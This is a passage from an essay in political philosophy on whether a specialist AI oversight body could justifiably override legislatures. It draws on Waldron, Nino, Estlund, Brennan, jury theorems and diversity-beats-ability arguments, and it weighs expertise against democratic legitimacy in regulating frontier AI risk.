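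Porter and Gibbons think such a system would not insult the citizens who had less power, as long as the inequality existed only to manage a difficult risk. They compare it with judicial review, which Rawls thought could be just. A constitutional court gives a few people powers of interpretation that everyone else lacks, but this does not imply that everyone else has a lower moral status.

Some democratic theorists reply that large groups can be wise even when their members are not. Porter and Gibbons answer that Condorcet's theorem helps only if the average voter is right more than half the time, and they doubt this is true on many important issues. Below that threshold, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. If 501 people vote independently and each is right 45 per cent of the time, the majority will be right only about once in a hundred votes. Porter and Gibbons also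 doubt that reforms would be enough. Giving more weight to younger voters, for instance, might shift an ignorant focus from the present to the future. They think better of chambers of randomly chosen citizens who hear from experts, but object that the proposals give these chambers mostly advisory powers. A chamber that screened out the least informed citizens might also do better.

Porter and Gibbons call their reason for dropping the requirement of democracy significant but not necessarily decisive, because other considerations, such as citizens' self-respect, might outweigh it. They do not say which political system would reduce existential risk the most, and they do not rule out democracy. Nor do they deny that today's democracies outperform today's dictatorships.

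These limits are far from enough to justify an AI oversight body with the power to cancel laws. Porter and Gibbons compare democracy to a horse with three legs in casts. Someone who sees it hobble past has reason to doubt that it will win every race, but still does not know which other horse to back. A country that created an extra-democratic body would be betting on one particular alternative. An ordinary majority could not end the experiment if it went badly, although a constitution could make the body's powers expire after ten years. Most of their evidence also concerns voters, whereas legislators have staff, hold hearings and can study subjects that their constituents never think about.

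### What a specialist AI body would add

None of these works proposes an AI oversight body with power over legislation. Doherty and Pevnick defend courts, and Porter and Gibbons compare whole political systems. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* defends giving officials wide discretion, but only where no other form of regulation would work, the aim is important enough to justify the risks of discretion, and supervision could achieve it. It concludes that frontier AI developers warrant such supervision, which supports having strong regulators but not letting them overrule a parliament. A case for letting an AI oversight body override legislation has to combine these arguments with the practical advantages that a specialist body might have.

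| Claimed advantage | Kind | How it could improve decisions | Could a legislature have it and keep the final say? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Knowledge | They can tell whether a test supports a developer's conclusions | Largely, by hiring advisers or reading the body's reports |
| Access to unreleased models | Information | Testers can find dangerous abilities before release | Largely, by requiring access for testers who report to it |
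| Confidential test results | Information | Members can use evidence that is too dangerous to publish | Partly, through closed briefings |
| Speed | Mostly information | A decision can rest on the latest tests | Yes, by delegating a power to block that it can later reverse |
| Long terms of office | Mostly motivation | Members need not please voters or a president | Not while its members face frequent elections |

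Speed is the hardest of these to classify. A body that can decide in a week can use this month's test results, while a legislature that needs a year will be working from old ones, but acting quickly does not in itmake anyone wiser. Long terms bring experience as well as independence, but they could also leave a member's knowledge out of date. Someone who last worked on AI models ten years ago may understand little about the current ones, and would then have to rely on staff, as legislators do.

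Each weakness of legislatures can be remedied without letting experts override them. Legislators who lack knowledge can get advice, and if they know what they should do but refuse to do it, judges or randomly chosen citizens could provide an independent check. The argument for an expert body is strongest when both problems occur together. Suppose that evaluators find that a new model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The legislature hears their evidence but votes to permit the model because its developer employs thousands of people in marginal districts. Further advice would achieve little. A court could strike down the law but might not be able to tell whether the evaluators were right. A body of independent experts could both assess the evidence and overturn the law. In Raz's terms, the legislators already have a compelling reason to keep their constituents alive, and they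 would act on it better by obeying the body.

The example does not show that the experts must hold the power themselves. Judges without scientific training often decide technical disputes after hearing witnesses from both sides, and a court could do the same here. The experts' advantage over the court is greatest when the evidence is hard for outsiders to evaluate, or when witnesses cannot discuss it openly.

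Confidentiality also makes it harder for a legislature to rely on advice. Members cannot openly debate a test that reveals how to make a weapon, so most would have to vote on a summary they could not check. However, selected members already receive military and intelligence secrets in closed sessions. They could question the evaluators and advise their colleagues, who would then have to trust other elected politicians instead of an unelected board.

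Even a body with all these advantages would have little special claim to decide how much danger is worth accepting. A constitution could therefore restrict it to judging how likely a model is to cause harm. For example, the legislature could make the trade-off in advance by setting a maximum acceptable probability of mass deaths, and the experts could cancel a law only if they found that it permitted a model whose risk exceeded that limit. This arrangement would work only if the experts were good forecasters.

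## The view that legislatures judge at least as well

Waldron makes the best-known case that legislatures judge at least as well as courts, but he limits it to societies that meet four conditions. Such a society has democratic institutions in reasonably good working order, including a legislature that all adults elect, and independent courts that also work reasonably well. Most of its people, including most officials, take individual and minority rights seriously, but they disagree persistently and in good faith about what those rights are.

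Waldron considers a legislature to be in good working order if its procedure is sound, with committee scrutiny, public hearings, several rounds of debate and usually two chambers. Such a legislature may still pass unjust laws. The argument may fail if one of its conditions is not met, and Waldron suggests that the United States may be a country where "peculiar legislative pathologies have developed". That matters here because most proposals for AI oversight are American. If developers' donations decided how Congress voted on AI, for example, Waldron's argument would do little to defend Congress.

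### How judges and legislators reason about rights

Waldron calls it mostly a myth that judges reason better because they see how a law affects a particular person, as defenders of courts often say. By the time a case reaches a supreme court, judges discuss the issue in general terms, and advocacy groups have often picked the plaintiff to illustrate a policy argument. Legislators also hear about individual cases, through lobbying and hearings, and can weigh them against the many other people a law affects. Waldron cites Christopher Eisgruber, a defender of judicial review, who concedes that judges hear from only a limited number of parties and may lack the information to judge a whole social or economic system. A court reviewing a ban on a training run would hear from the government and the developer, but perhaps not from anyone who expected to benefit from the model or feared it.

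Waldron also doubts that a bill of rights directs judges to the right questions. He argues that its drafters often chose vague wording to cover up their disagreements, so the text is a poor guide to resolving them. Judges still have to tie their conclusions to that text and to earlier decisions, partly because they worry about their own authority to decide. In the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Roe v. Wade* (1973), which established a right to abortion and is about fifty pages long, Waldron finds only a couple of paragraphs on why reproductive choice matters morally, and a few more on the status of the fetus that mostly record how opinions differ.

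Waldron compares this with how the House of Commons debated a bill to liberalise abortion law in 1966. The main debate fills about a hundred pages of the official record. Members of both parties spoke on both sides, and they discussed the fetus, the situation of pregnant women and what the law could achieve. Even opponents who could see they were going to lose praised the way the House had heard them.

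This is one debate, and Waldron chose it because it was unusually good. The parties had also suspended their normal discipline so that members could vote as they thought right. The example shows that a legislature can reason well about a hard moral question, but not how often it does. Waldron answers that a legislature is failing at its job when it makes hasty or sectarian laws, whereas a court is doing its job properly when it dwells on texts and precedents. That is a fair point about what each institution is for, but someone deciding which to trust also needs to know how often each one fails, which experiments on legislators and judges could help establish.

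In *Judges as moral reasoners*, Waldron makes the argument less one-sided. Judges and legislators both decide on behalf of a whole society, but in different ways. Judges try to settle a case in keeping with how the society has treated similar cases, and Waldron grants that they are very good at this and legislators are not. Legislators can take a question afresh, set out the competing views and vote. So the better institution depends on whether the society needs a new decision or one that fits its past commitments. Where it needs a new one, Waldron thinks a legislature's moral reasoning may be preferable because law does not distort it, even though it is cruder than a court's.

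Few constitutions or precedents cover how much catastrophic risk an AI developer may impose on the public, so on Waldron's account a legislature should decide. But his argument is much stronger against a court than against a board of AI scientists, which would not have two centuries of precedent to follow and could discuss the risk directly. The board might still fail to do so if it concentrated on dangers that existing tests can measure.

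Waldron also denies that judges escape the pressures that distort legislation. In 1944 the Supreme Court refused to protect Americans of Japanese descent from internment, and in 1842 it struck down a state law that protected Black Americans from slave-catchers. The 1842 case shows that a court can do as much harm by stepping in as by failing to. Between 1880 and 1935, American courts struck down about 170 labour laws. An AI body with the power to strike down statutes could likewise remove a safety law that the public needed. The legal scholar Richard Fallon has replied to Waldron that a second check on legislation can still be worth having, but this defence doesn't depend on judges knowing better than legislatures.

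### Why deliberation might improve judgement

Waldron mostly argues that courts have no clear advantage. Nino goes further and gives reasons to expect democratic decisions to be better. He holds that a person thinking alone can reach the right answer to a moral question, but that discussion and decision by everyone concerned are considerably more reliable.

Nino gives four reasons. The people affected take part, so they can state their interests. They must justify their proposals to each other by principles an impartial person could accept, which rules out some selfish proposals. Nobody knows in advance who will be in the majority, so each side tries to satisfy as many people as it can. Finally, Nino relies on Condorcet's theorem about majorities.

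Nino admits that majority rule is riskier than unanimity, because a majority can ignore everyone else. But a small group of judges can ignore people too. He therefore thinks that judges should normally apply a democratic law even when they feel sure that it is wrong. If they made an exception every time they felt sure, their own judgment would always override the democratic process, which he considers more reliable. He calls the opposite view "epistemic moral elitism".

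Nino then allows three exceptions. Judges may step in to protect the democratic process, including free speech and the right to vote, because democratic decisions deserve trust only if the process works. They may also strike down laws that impose an ideal of personal virtue, such as a ban on possessing drugs for one's own use, because discussion is valuable for balancing people's interests and such laws do not balance them. Finally, judges may protect the constitution as a continuing social practice. None of these exceptions depends on judges having special knowledge or would let a scientific board strike down a law because it had assessed the risk differently.

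Nino's case is strongest on trade-offs, where people's own interests are part of the evidence. It is weaker on whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, since a person can be in danger from a model without knowing anything about it. It also depends on those affected taking part. Foreigners, children and future generations could all die in an AI catastrophe, and none of them can vote for the legislature that permits it. An expert board would not represent them either, though its founders could instruct it to consider them.

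Györfi calls the legislature's wider range of perspectives cognitive diversity, meaning differences in what people know and how they approach a problem. In his University of Aberdeen essay, he does not expect everyone to accept that this diversity makes legislatures better than courts at working out what abstract rights require, and he says the strength of the arguments varies from country to country. Venter (2017), in *Against the New Constitutionalism (Book Review)*, notes that Györfi limits his conclusion to mature democracies. Venter also reports Györfi's observation that judges bargain with each other and anticipate how other branches will react. This suggests that even their independence, which Györfi sees as their main asset, is incomplete.

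### What the jury theorem says about size

Judges settle disagreements by voting, as legislators do, but because they represent nobody, they cannot defend the practice as fair to constituents. Waldron suspects that any deeper defence of the Supreme Court's five-to-four decisions would depend on the claim that majorities tend to be right. In *Five to Four* he asks whether voting can be justified this way at all. If it can, the same argument favours much larger bodies, such as legislatures.

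Condorcet's jury theorem supplies the exact figures. Suppose that an odd number of people, n, vote on a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer. Each is right with probability p, and one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The chance that the majority is right is the sum, for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. With three voters who are each right 70 per cent of the time, all three are right 34.3 per cent of the time and exactly two are right 44.1 per cent of the time. The majority is therefore right 78.4 per cent of the time, which is better than any one of them. If p is above one half, the figure rises towards 100 per cent as the group grows. If p is below one half, it falls towards zero.

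The table applies the formula to a court of nine and to a chamber of 435, the size of the US House of Representatives.

| Voters | Each is right | How they vote | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 judges | 70% | Independently | About 90% |
| 9 judges | 70% | As three independent blocs of three | About 78% |
| 435 legislators | 55% | Independently | About 98% |
| 435 legislators | 51% | Independently | About 66% |
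| 435 legislators | 55% | As five independent blocs of 87 | About 59% |
| 435 legislators | 45% | Independently | About 2% |

If 435 legislators judge independently and are each right 55 per cent of the time, nine judges would each have to be right just over 80 per cent of the time to be as reliable by majority vote. *Epistemic aspects of representative government* (Goodin and Spiekermann, 2011) sets this reasoning against the claim in *The Federalist*, the essays that defended the US Constitution, that a small and better-informed group would choose a president more wisely than the general public.

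But the result depends heavily on the legislators' accuracy. If they are right 51 per cent of the time instead of 55, the chamber does worse than a single judge. Nobody can measure legislators' accuracy on questions like AI risk to within four percentage points, so the theorem cannot show which institution is better. Condorcet doubted whether the average voter would be right more than half the time.

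Party discipline matters just as much. In the table, each bloc follows a leader who is right 55 per cent of the time, so 435 people contribute only five judgements. If each bloc decided its position by a vote in which its members judged independently, each bloc would be right about 83 per cent of the time and the chamber about 96 per cent. In a chamber with two perfectly disciplined parties, the larger party always wins, so the chamber is only as accurate as that party's leaders. The free vote of 1966 came much closer to what the theorem requires than an ordinary party vote does.

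Judges influence one another too. *Courts of Many Minds* (Spiekermann and Goodin 2012) uses the theorem to examine what happens when courts follow past or foreign courts, and when opinion leaders sway the public. Agreement among eleven courts is weaker evidence that a decision is right if ten of them copied the eleventh than if each reached it separately.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes these theorems as the technical core of epistemic arguments for democracy, and reviews versions with more appropriate premises than Condorcet's. Condorcet's version leaves out much of what legislatures do. Members draft and amend proposals before voting, and whoever controls the agenda decides which proposals reach a vote. The theorem also counts all errors alike, though permitting a catastrophic model is far worse than delaying a safe one. Finally, it assumes that mistakes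 are independent, but 435 legislators who rely on the same misleading safety test may all be wrong together.

### Whether diversity can beat ability

The case for large groups rests on discussion as well as voting, since people can improve on each other's ideas. *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges* (Schwartzberg 2015) describes a school of thought that justifies democracy by the capacity of the many to make correct decisions. Its proponents often cite Lu Hong and Scott Page's 2004 argument that a group of diverse problem-solvers can outperform a group of the most able ones.

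Hong and Page simulated a search for the highest value on a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value. Each problem-solver had three step lengths, such as 2, 7 and 11. It checked the points at those distances ahead, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when it found none. In a team, another member then continued from where it stopped. Teams of ten solvers chosen at random reached slightly higher values on average than teams of the ten best individuals. The best individuals tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

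Hong and Page also proved a theorem that assumes no single solver always finds the highest point, but wherever a search gets stuck, at least one solver in the pool can improve on it. A large enough random team will then almost certainly include the solvers it needs to keep improving. If the pool is huge, however, a team of top performers will consist of near-copies of the best solver, who sometimes fails.

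The political theorist Hélène Landemore used this result in *Democratic Reason* (2012) to argue that the many can govern more wisely than the few. Nobody can know in advance which perspectives a future problem will require, so Landemore recommends including many people in the discussion and then settling any remaining disagreements by majority vote. Her argument favours a legislature over a court, and it favours a random sample of citizens even more, since legislators tend to be richer and better educated than the people they represent.

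Mathematicians have criticized the argument. In the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in 2014, Abigail Thompson identified an error in the theorem as stated and argued that the corrected version adds little to its assumptions. The "able" team is in effect one solver repeated many times, and it loses to a team that is assumed to always be able to make progress. Thompson also thought the simulation showed the benefits of randomness in a search, not of diversity among people. Álvaro Romaniega later extended the criticism to Landemore's use of the theorem. Defenders have replied that the error is easy to fix and that a simple theorem can still be informative.

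The simulation's result depends on the kind of problem. Patrick Grim and colleagues found in 2019 that a group of the best performers can beat a mixed group when values on the ring vary more smoothly, because a method that works in one place then tends to work in others. So if skill at assessing today's AI models carries over to tomorrow's, a panel of the best assessors may well do better than a mixed group. The model also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as an improvement, which isn't true of legislators who disagree about whether faster medical progress is worth a small risk of catastrophe.

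In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio (2023) likens a dictator to a machine-learning system trained by maximum likelihood, which settles on the one interpretation that best fits its data. He argues that democratic decision-making is more like Bayesian reasoning, which weighs every plausible interpretation by its probability. Suppose the evidence makes it 80 per cent likely that a model is safe and 20 per cent likely that it will escape control. Acting only on the likelier interpretation means releasing the model, but weighing both would probably mean holding it back.

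Bengio compares democracies with dictatorships, but an expert panel could weigh several hypotheses as well as a legislature could. Legislators also don't weigh hypotheses merely by taking a majority vote. If 80 per cent of them believe the model is safe and vote on that belief, they will release it, as the dictator would. His comparison applies to a legislature only if debate makes its members take the minority's hypothesis into account, for example by attaching conditions to the release.

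### Borrowing the experts

A legislature can also consult the scientists who might sit on an expert board. For example, the US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study scientific and technical questions for its committees. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the office, which produced about 750 studies before Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

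A legislature that borrows expertise in this way can judge as well as a board that relies on the same experts. Suppose a team of evaluators correctly says whether a model is dangerous 90 per cent of the time. A board or a legislature that always follows the team will be right just as often. The board does better only if it can tell when the evaluators are wrong, or if the legislature fails to listen to them.

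Legislatures do sometimes fail to listen. In 1984 the office published a paper on President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles from space. The office found the prospect of a near-perfect defence too remote to serve as a basis for national policy. Congress went on funding the programme for years, though often at less than the president asked for. In 1995 Congress abolished the office, which an ordinary majority could do because only a statute and an annual budget protected it.

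Legislators who ignore advice are not always making a mistake, though defenders of override can point to this history. Some members may have doubted that the missile defence would be near-perfect but still wanted a partial one, or a bargaining chip against the Soviet Union. A technical office has no special authority on whether either was worth having. When legislators ignore a finding to please a donor, the problem is a lack of independence rather than a lack of knowledge.

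### An independent and diverse third body

Györfi suggests a third institution, independent like a court but more diverse, though he leaves open what it would look like. An argument against legislatures could therefore favor such an institution, but people often treat it as an argument for judges.

One candidate is a group of citizens chosen by lot. *Rights, Minipublics, and Judicial Review* accepts many of Waldron's premises but rejects his conclusion that elected legislatures should prevail over courts. It considers small assemblies of citizens as an alternative. According to *Reimagining Democracy for AI*, random selection removes many of the perverse incentives of electoral politics. The members need pay, help with childcare, briefing materials and access to experts, and they often spend forty hours or more on a single issue.

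*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of this kind for AI. After a three-month briefing on the technology, 100 randomly selected Americans would serve for two years. They would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out the values a developer trains its models to follow. Candidate constitutions could come from AI companies, research organisations or any member of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures. CAISI would test how models trained on each one behave and could recall the council if AI advanced enough to make a constitution inadequate. A developer would have to train its model on one of the three to win federal contracts that require it.

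The council could not overrule a statute, and a developer could ignore it by giving up those contracts. It is therefore not an extra-democratic body and does not have to judge better than Congress. Frazier mainly argues that the public should have a say in documents that a few companies now write. But the council's members would come from across the country and would not need to seek re-election, which are the two features that Györfi wants to combine.

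The council's weak point is the briefing. Experts in government and industry would compile the materials, so the developers whose documents were competing could influence what the members learned about them. By the jury theorem, if 101 members voted independently and each was right 55 per cent of the time, the majority would be right about 84 per cent of the time. A briefing that raised each member to 60 per cent would raise the majority to about 98 per cent. However, if the briefing left out an important danger, most members would probably miss it, and adding more members would not help.

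## The view that knowing better gives no right to overrule

Some philosophers deny that judging better than the legislature would give an AI oversight body the right to overrule it. Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, accepts that political questions can have correct answers and that some people know more of them than others. But he calls the step from "she knows what we should do" to "she may make us do it" the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor knows more about medicine than her patients, yet her right to operate on them comes mainly from their consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis, and Estlund argues that expertise alone cannot provide it. If he is right, an oversight body could fully meet the qualification requirement and still have no right to cancel a law.

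### Estlund's test

Estlund argues that a state may enforce its commands only if it can justify doing so in terms acceptable to all qualified points of view. He leaves "qualified" largely undefined, but excludes crazy and vicious views, so a racist's objection cannot defeat the case for letting everyone vote. Mistaken views can still count, so even if the pope knew God's will, the state could not justify coercing atheists by appealing to Catholic doctrine. In *Expertboss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund extends the point to economists, whose expertise is closer than the pope's to that of AI scientists.

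Estlund argues that democracy does not fail the same test just because some people reject it. A majority does rule a minority on each vote, but giving some people more votes puts the rest under their rule formally and permanently. This extra inequality needs its own justification, and without one, equal power is the default. Estlund also thinks results matter. A coin toss would be as fair as an election, so democracy must do better than chance. He wants the method that decides best among those that pass his test.

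Estlund's main target is Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. He grants that education improves political judgement, but points out that educated people may share biases that do more harm than their education does good. Even if a sample of them matched the population by race, class and gender, a critic might still suspect that it contained too many racists, which nobody could check in practice, or that it had some bias nobody had yet identified. Estlund thinks even this last suspicion is reasonable enough to count as an objection, given how privileged groups have ruled in the past, and that the critic does not have to show that the bias exists.

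An AI board would invite the same suspicion. People who already fear AI may be more likely to study its dangers, while people who have worked for developers may own shares in those companies. Even if a constitution reserved half the seats for each group, a reasonable person could still wonder whether everyone who builds a career on AI overrates its importance.

A suspicion that needs no evidence could exclude almost any group of experts, including some that most people accept. Estlund is unsure whether he wants to reject the greater power of judges and appointed officials. Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, argues that Estlund's test does not even rule out extra votes for some citizens. The objection is also weaker on narrow factual questions. If a biased board misreported whether a model gives working instructions for a pathogen, other laboratories could repeat its test.

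A legislature can claim some expertise without facing this objection. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-functioning representative democracy already produces a kind of rule by the knowledgeable, and that neither disagreement about who the experts are nor concern about hidden biases undermines it. Voters can each apply their own standard of competence when they choose a representative, so they don't have to agree on an official standard.

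### Viehoff's argument from finding the expert

In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff (2016) reaches a similar conclusion without having to decide whose objections count. He starts from an idea like Raz's, that an expert's authority depends on helping people do what they already have reason to do. The expert can help them only if they are better at finding the expert than at answering the question themselves. Suppose a citizen is right 65 per cent of the time on her own, a real expert 90 per cent and an impostor 40 per cent. Obeying whoever looks like the expert will improve her decisions only if she picks the real one more than half the time.

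Political authority also requires most citizens to have reason to obey the same expert. People can often agree on a good shoemaker, because they can tell whether shoes fit without knowing how to make them. But to check someone's record on moral questions, they must compare it with their own considered views, so people with different views will choose different experts. They might agree more easily on who is unbiased, but too many people are unbiased for that to single out a ruler.

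Citizens could in principle benefit from obeying experts without knowing why, as young children benefit from obeying their parents. Viehoff doubts that this would last in politics. Power brings money and status, so ambitious people would acquire whatever mark identified the rulers without acquiring the expertise. Citizens who did not know that the mark was meant to show expertise would go on obeying them.

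Viehoff's argument allows for appointing experts to an office whose authority comes from something other than their expertise, such as the need for a common set of rules. Citizens then benefit from an able officeholder even if they cannot recognise her ability. But he warns constitution-makers against fixing the qualifications for decades, because the problems will change. A charter that reserved seats for specialists in today's language models might exclude the people who best understand whatever replaces them.

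Suppose a democratic decision has obliged citizens to minimise the spread of disease, and they can best do so by obeying the government's chief scientist. Viehoff allows that the scientist may then have authority over them, but he does not treat this as a core case of political authority, because the scientist is not deciding how much disease prevention matters compared with everything else. An AI oversight body could be in the scientist's position if a democratically adopted constitution set the level of risk it had to enforce. If the body chose the level itself, it would be making the kind of decision for which Viehoff thinks expertise gives no authority.

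### A dilemma about constitutional courts

Constitutional judges already overrule legislatures, so anyone who denies that expertise confers this right has to explain theirs. Federica Liveriero and Daniele Santoro try to do so in *Proceduralism and the Epistemic Dilemma of Supreme Courts*. They defend a form of proceduralism, the view that democratic decisions bind because the procedure treats people as equals, whatever the quality of the result. They set out a dilemma for their own side, which runs roughly as follows:

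1. Citizens are epistemic peers, meaning that any of them may be wrong, so each must treat the others as equally entitled to a hearing and to reasons.
2. Fair procedures can still produce unjust results. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, the burdens of new surveillance and profiling fell heavily on Muslims.
3. Supreme courts correct such results by interpreting the constitution and striking down laws.
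4. This gives judges an epistemic privilege, since their reading of the constitution prevails over everyone else's because of their role and expertise.
5. So proceduralists must either reject the privilege or accept that citizens are not peers on constitutional questions.

Liveriero and Santoro sometimes strengthen the first step by describing citizens as equally likely to be mistaken. That is hard to believe about, say, the chemistry of nerve agents. They don't need this claim, because they also argue that an expert who is less likely to err could still be wrong and therefore owes others a justification. But relying on this weaker claim weakens the dilemma, because a court that publishes its reasoning has given the losing side a justification. The court has not given that side an equal say in the decision, but Waldron can object to that without mentioning anyone's knowledge.

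Liveriero and Santoro respond to this problem by calling the judges' power a prerogative instead of a privilege. A police officer may use force because the law attaches that power to the job, within limits, and not because the officer is a better person than other citizens. Likewise, a judge's power comes from the constitution, and the judge may use it only to protect the fundamental rights in it. Citizens share the constitution as a common frame of reference, much as people who disagree can share a fair procedure. They can bring cases when the state violates their rights, and they can read and criticise the judges' opinions. Liveriero and Santoro contrast the judges' power with a head of state's veto, which involves no judgement about whether a law is constitutional.

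The solution is less convincing when judges disagree about what the rights are. Liveriero and Santoro cite *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), in which the US Supreme Court recognised a right to same-sex marriage, as a landmark of judicial protection. The justices split five to four while interpreting the same constitution. In 2022 the Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* (1973) and held that the Constitution contains no right to abortion, although the relevant wording had not changed since *Roe*. The political theorist Richard Bellamy, quoted in Hickey's *Legitimacy—not Justice—and the Case for Judicial Review* (2022), sees "no good grounds for believing that judges can succeed" in finding the true theory of justice where philosophers since Plato have failed.

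Liveriero and Santoro think that finding the best balance between conflicting values requires legal knowledge and the political wisdom to foresee long-term consequences. They argue that only constitutional courts can ensure the balance stays within the constitution. But if the judges' political wisdom decides the case, they again have a privilege based on knowing better. Liveriero and Santoro acknowledge the objection that having the last word is still a privilege, and reply that courts use it to uphold the principles that make a state democratic. That reply works only for people who accept the court's reading of those principles.

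Still, a constitution limits judges. They can't strike down a law just because they think it's unwise, and their own opinions hardly matter where the text is precise, as with the rule that a US president must be at least 35.

Hickey, who defends judicial review, suggests a different basis for it. He separates the justice of a state's laws from its legitimacy, meaning its right to make people comply with laws they may think unjust. Good policies alone do not entitle a state to rule, just as efficiency does not entitle an insurance company to force anyone to become a customer. Hickey agrees with critics of courts that legitimacy should come first in designing institutions, but denies that most defenders of judicial review rely on the claim that judges know best. A court defended on grounds of legitimacy needs a role that people who lose their cases still have reason to accept, but it does not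 need to find the true theory of rights.

### What text would bind an AI body

A court that interprets a vague bill of rights at least starts from a text its country has adopted, but an AI body would have no comparable text. No national constitution or major treaty specifies how much catastrophic risk from AI a government may allow, and existing standards mostly leave the level open. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies each promised to set their own thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. Developers that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also define their own criteria for acceptable risk. The FRONTIER Act puts numbers on the harm it covers, but officials would still have to decide how likely the harm must be. It would also be an ordinary statute, so it would not bind Congress.

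Governments have endorsed no figure for AI that a court could use to apply a general right to life. The Dutch Supreme Court had such a figure for climate change in 2019, when it relied on the European Convention on Human Rights to order the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25 per cent from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The figure is not in the Convention. The judges drew it from climate science and from international negotiations in which governments had repeatedly recognised the need for cuts of that size.

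An AI body would therefore have to choose the acceptable level of risk itself, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did in 1986. The Commission adopted the goal that a reactor should add no more than 0.1 per cent to nearby residents' risk of sudden death from other accidents. Congress could have passed a law setting a stricter or looser goal. If an extra-democratic body chose badly, the legislature could not change its choice in this way.

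Liveriero and Santoro's reason for correcting legislatures also fits AI poorly. They want courts to step in when a majority fails to give some people's claims equal consideration. A law that permits a dangerous model may expose the legislators who voted for it to the same danger as everyone else, so it may be reckless without treating anyone as less than an equal. Their argument would support intervention mainly where the law placed the danger on a group whose claims the legislature had ignored.

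A constitutional amendment could supply the missing charter by setting a limit on the probability of mass deaths. The body would then be in the position of Viehoff's chief scientist, but it would still have to estimate the risk. If the limit were 1 per cent and respectable estimates ranged from 0.1 to 10 per cent, the body's choice of estimate would decide the case, so the limit would constrain it little more than the word "unreasonable" does.

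### Whether an expert-led approach could justify coercion

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, consider whether experts or the people affected should choose the norms built into AI systems. They consider coercion a more pressing worry than authority, because an AI system can stop people from doing things without commanding them. In one example, an AI assistant refuses to buy meat. Its user is not coerced if she can easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop herself, but she may be if everyone has to shop through that one system. Experts could therefore avoid coercing people by ensuring that people can always choose between systems with different norms.

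An oversight body cannot avoid coercion in this way. If it forbids a training run, the ban applies to every developer in the country. If it strikes down a safety law, people who never use the model have to live with the danger.

Steingrüber and Baum suggest that experts could instead try to justify the coercion with a rule designed for moral uncertainty, called "maximise expected choiceworthiness". To apply it, they would assign each moral view a probability, multiply it by how good or bad an option is on that view, add the results, and choose the option with the highest total. Suppose a board gives an 80 per cent probability to a view on which permitting a model is worth 10, and 20 per cent to a view on which it is worth minus 100. If blocking the model is worth zero on both views, permitting it has a total of 8 − 20 = −12, so the board should block it. If the probabilities were 95 and 5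 per cent, the total would be 9.5 − 5 = 4.5, and the board should permit it.

The rule gives an answer even when people disagree about morality, but the answer depends on probabilities and scores the board has chosen. Steingrüber and Baum note that the justification can be no stronger than the case for the rule. Under Estlund's test, the board would also have to defend the rule to reasonable people who reject it.

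Democratic approaches also have difficulties, because rules for voting and discussion rest on moral assumptions that some people may reject, and the norms everyone can agree on may be too weak to regulate AI effectively. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither approach may be enough alone, and favour combining expert judgement with public participation in at least some settings.

### The claim to competent decisions

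Defenders of epistocracy can respond to Estlund's question by asking what entitles incompetent people to rule. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan (2011) imagines three juries. One ignores the evidence, another relies on bizarre conspiracy theories, and the third convicts a man because he is a Muslim. Brennan argues that a defendant has no duty to accept such a verdict, even if it is correct, because the jury has exposed him to undue risk.

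Brennan generalises this into the competence principle, which holds that it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, through a decision made incompetently or in a morally unreasonable way. It is also unjust for a generally incompetent or unreasonable body to make such decisions. A jury's good record in other cases does not excuse a careless verdict. Brennan applies the principle to governments and voters too, since citizens cannot opt out of a disastrous war or economic policy.

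Brennan says this argument avoids the expert/boss fallacy, because it disqualifies incompetent people without claiming that experts should rule. He proposes requiring citizens to pass an exam before they can vote. He concedes for the sake of argument that the exam would fail Estlund's test, but he considers it a smaller injustice than letting incompetent voters impose their decisions on everyone. He compares it to the voting age, which also draws a line that reasonable people can dispute. He admits that a party in power might abuse the exam and that nobody knows how well it would work. He suggests trying it in one American state first.

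The competence principle is especially persuasive when harm is irreversible. A court can release a prisoner whom a careless jury convicted, but not after the state has executed him. Similarly, a legislature that carelessly permits a model to escape human control may have no remedy. The victims could fairly ask what right the majority had to risk their lives.

This is a strong case for some check on legislatures, but it does not show that experts should have the final say. The competence principle sets a minimum standard, whereas the qualification requirement compares two institutions. A legislature that studies the evidence and accepts a small risk for the sake of new medicines has acted competently, even if a board of scientists would have decided better. The principle also applies to the board. If it blocked a useful medical model because of an unreliable forecast, patients could raise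 the same objection as the defendant.

The comparison with juries also suggests a more limited remedy. When jurors have ignored the evidence, an appeal court can order a new trial without deciding the defendant's guilt itself. Similarly, in a 2010 case about welfare payments, Germany's Constitutional Court found that the legislature had not calculated the basic allowance by a transparent and realistic method. The court gave the legislature until the end of the year to recalculate it, but did not set the amount.

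An AI body with this power could send back a law that legislators had passed without considering the evaluators' findings. It could suspend the law in the meantime if the model might do permanent harm, but it could not cancel the law merely because it weighed the risk differently. In a passage that Brennan quotes, Estlund grants that handing the right issues to the right experts would improve decisions, but says the hard part is "knowing, and publicly justifying, which experts to rely on for which issues". This body could answer him more easily, because to send back a law over unread safety tests, it would only have to show that legislators had not read them.

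## The view that a second check need not know better

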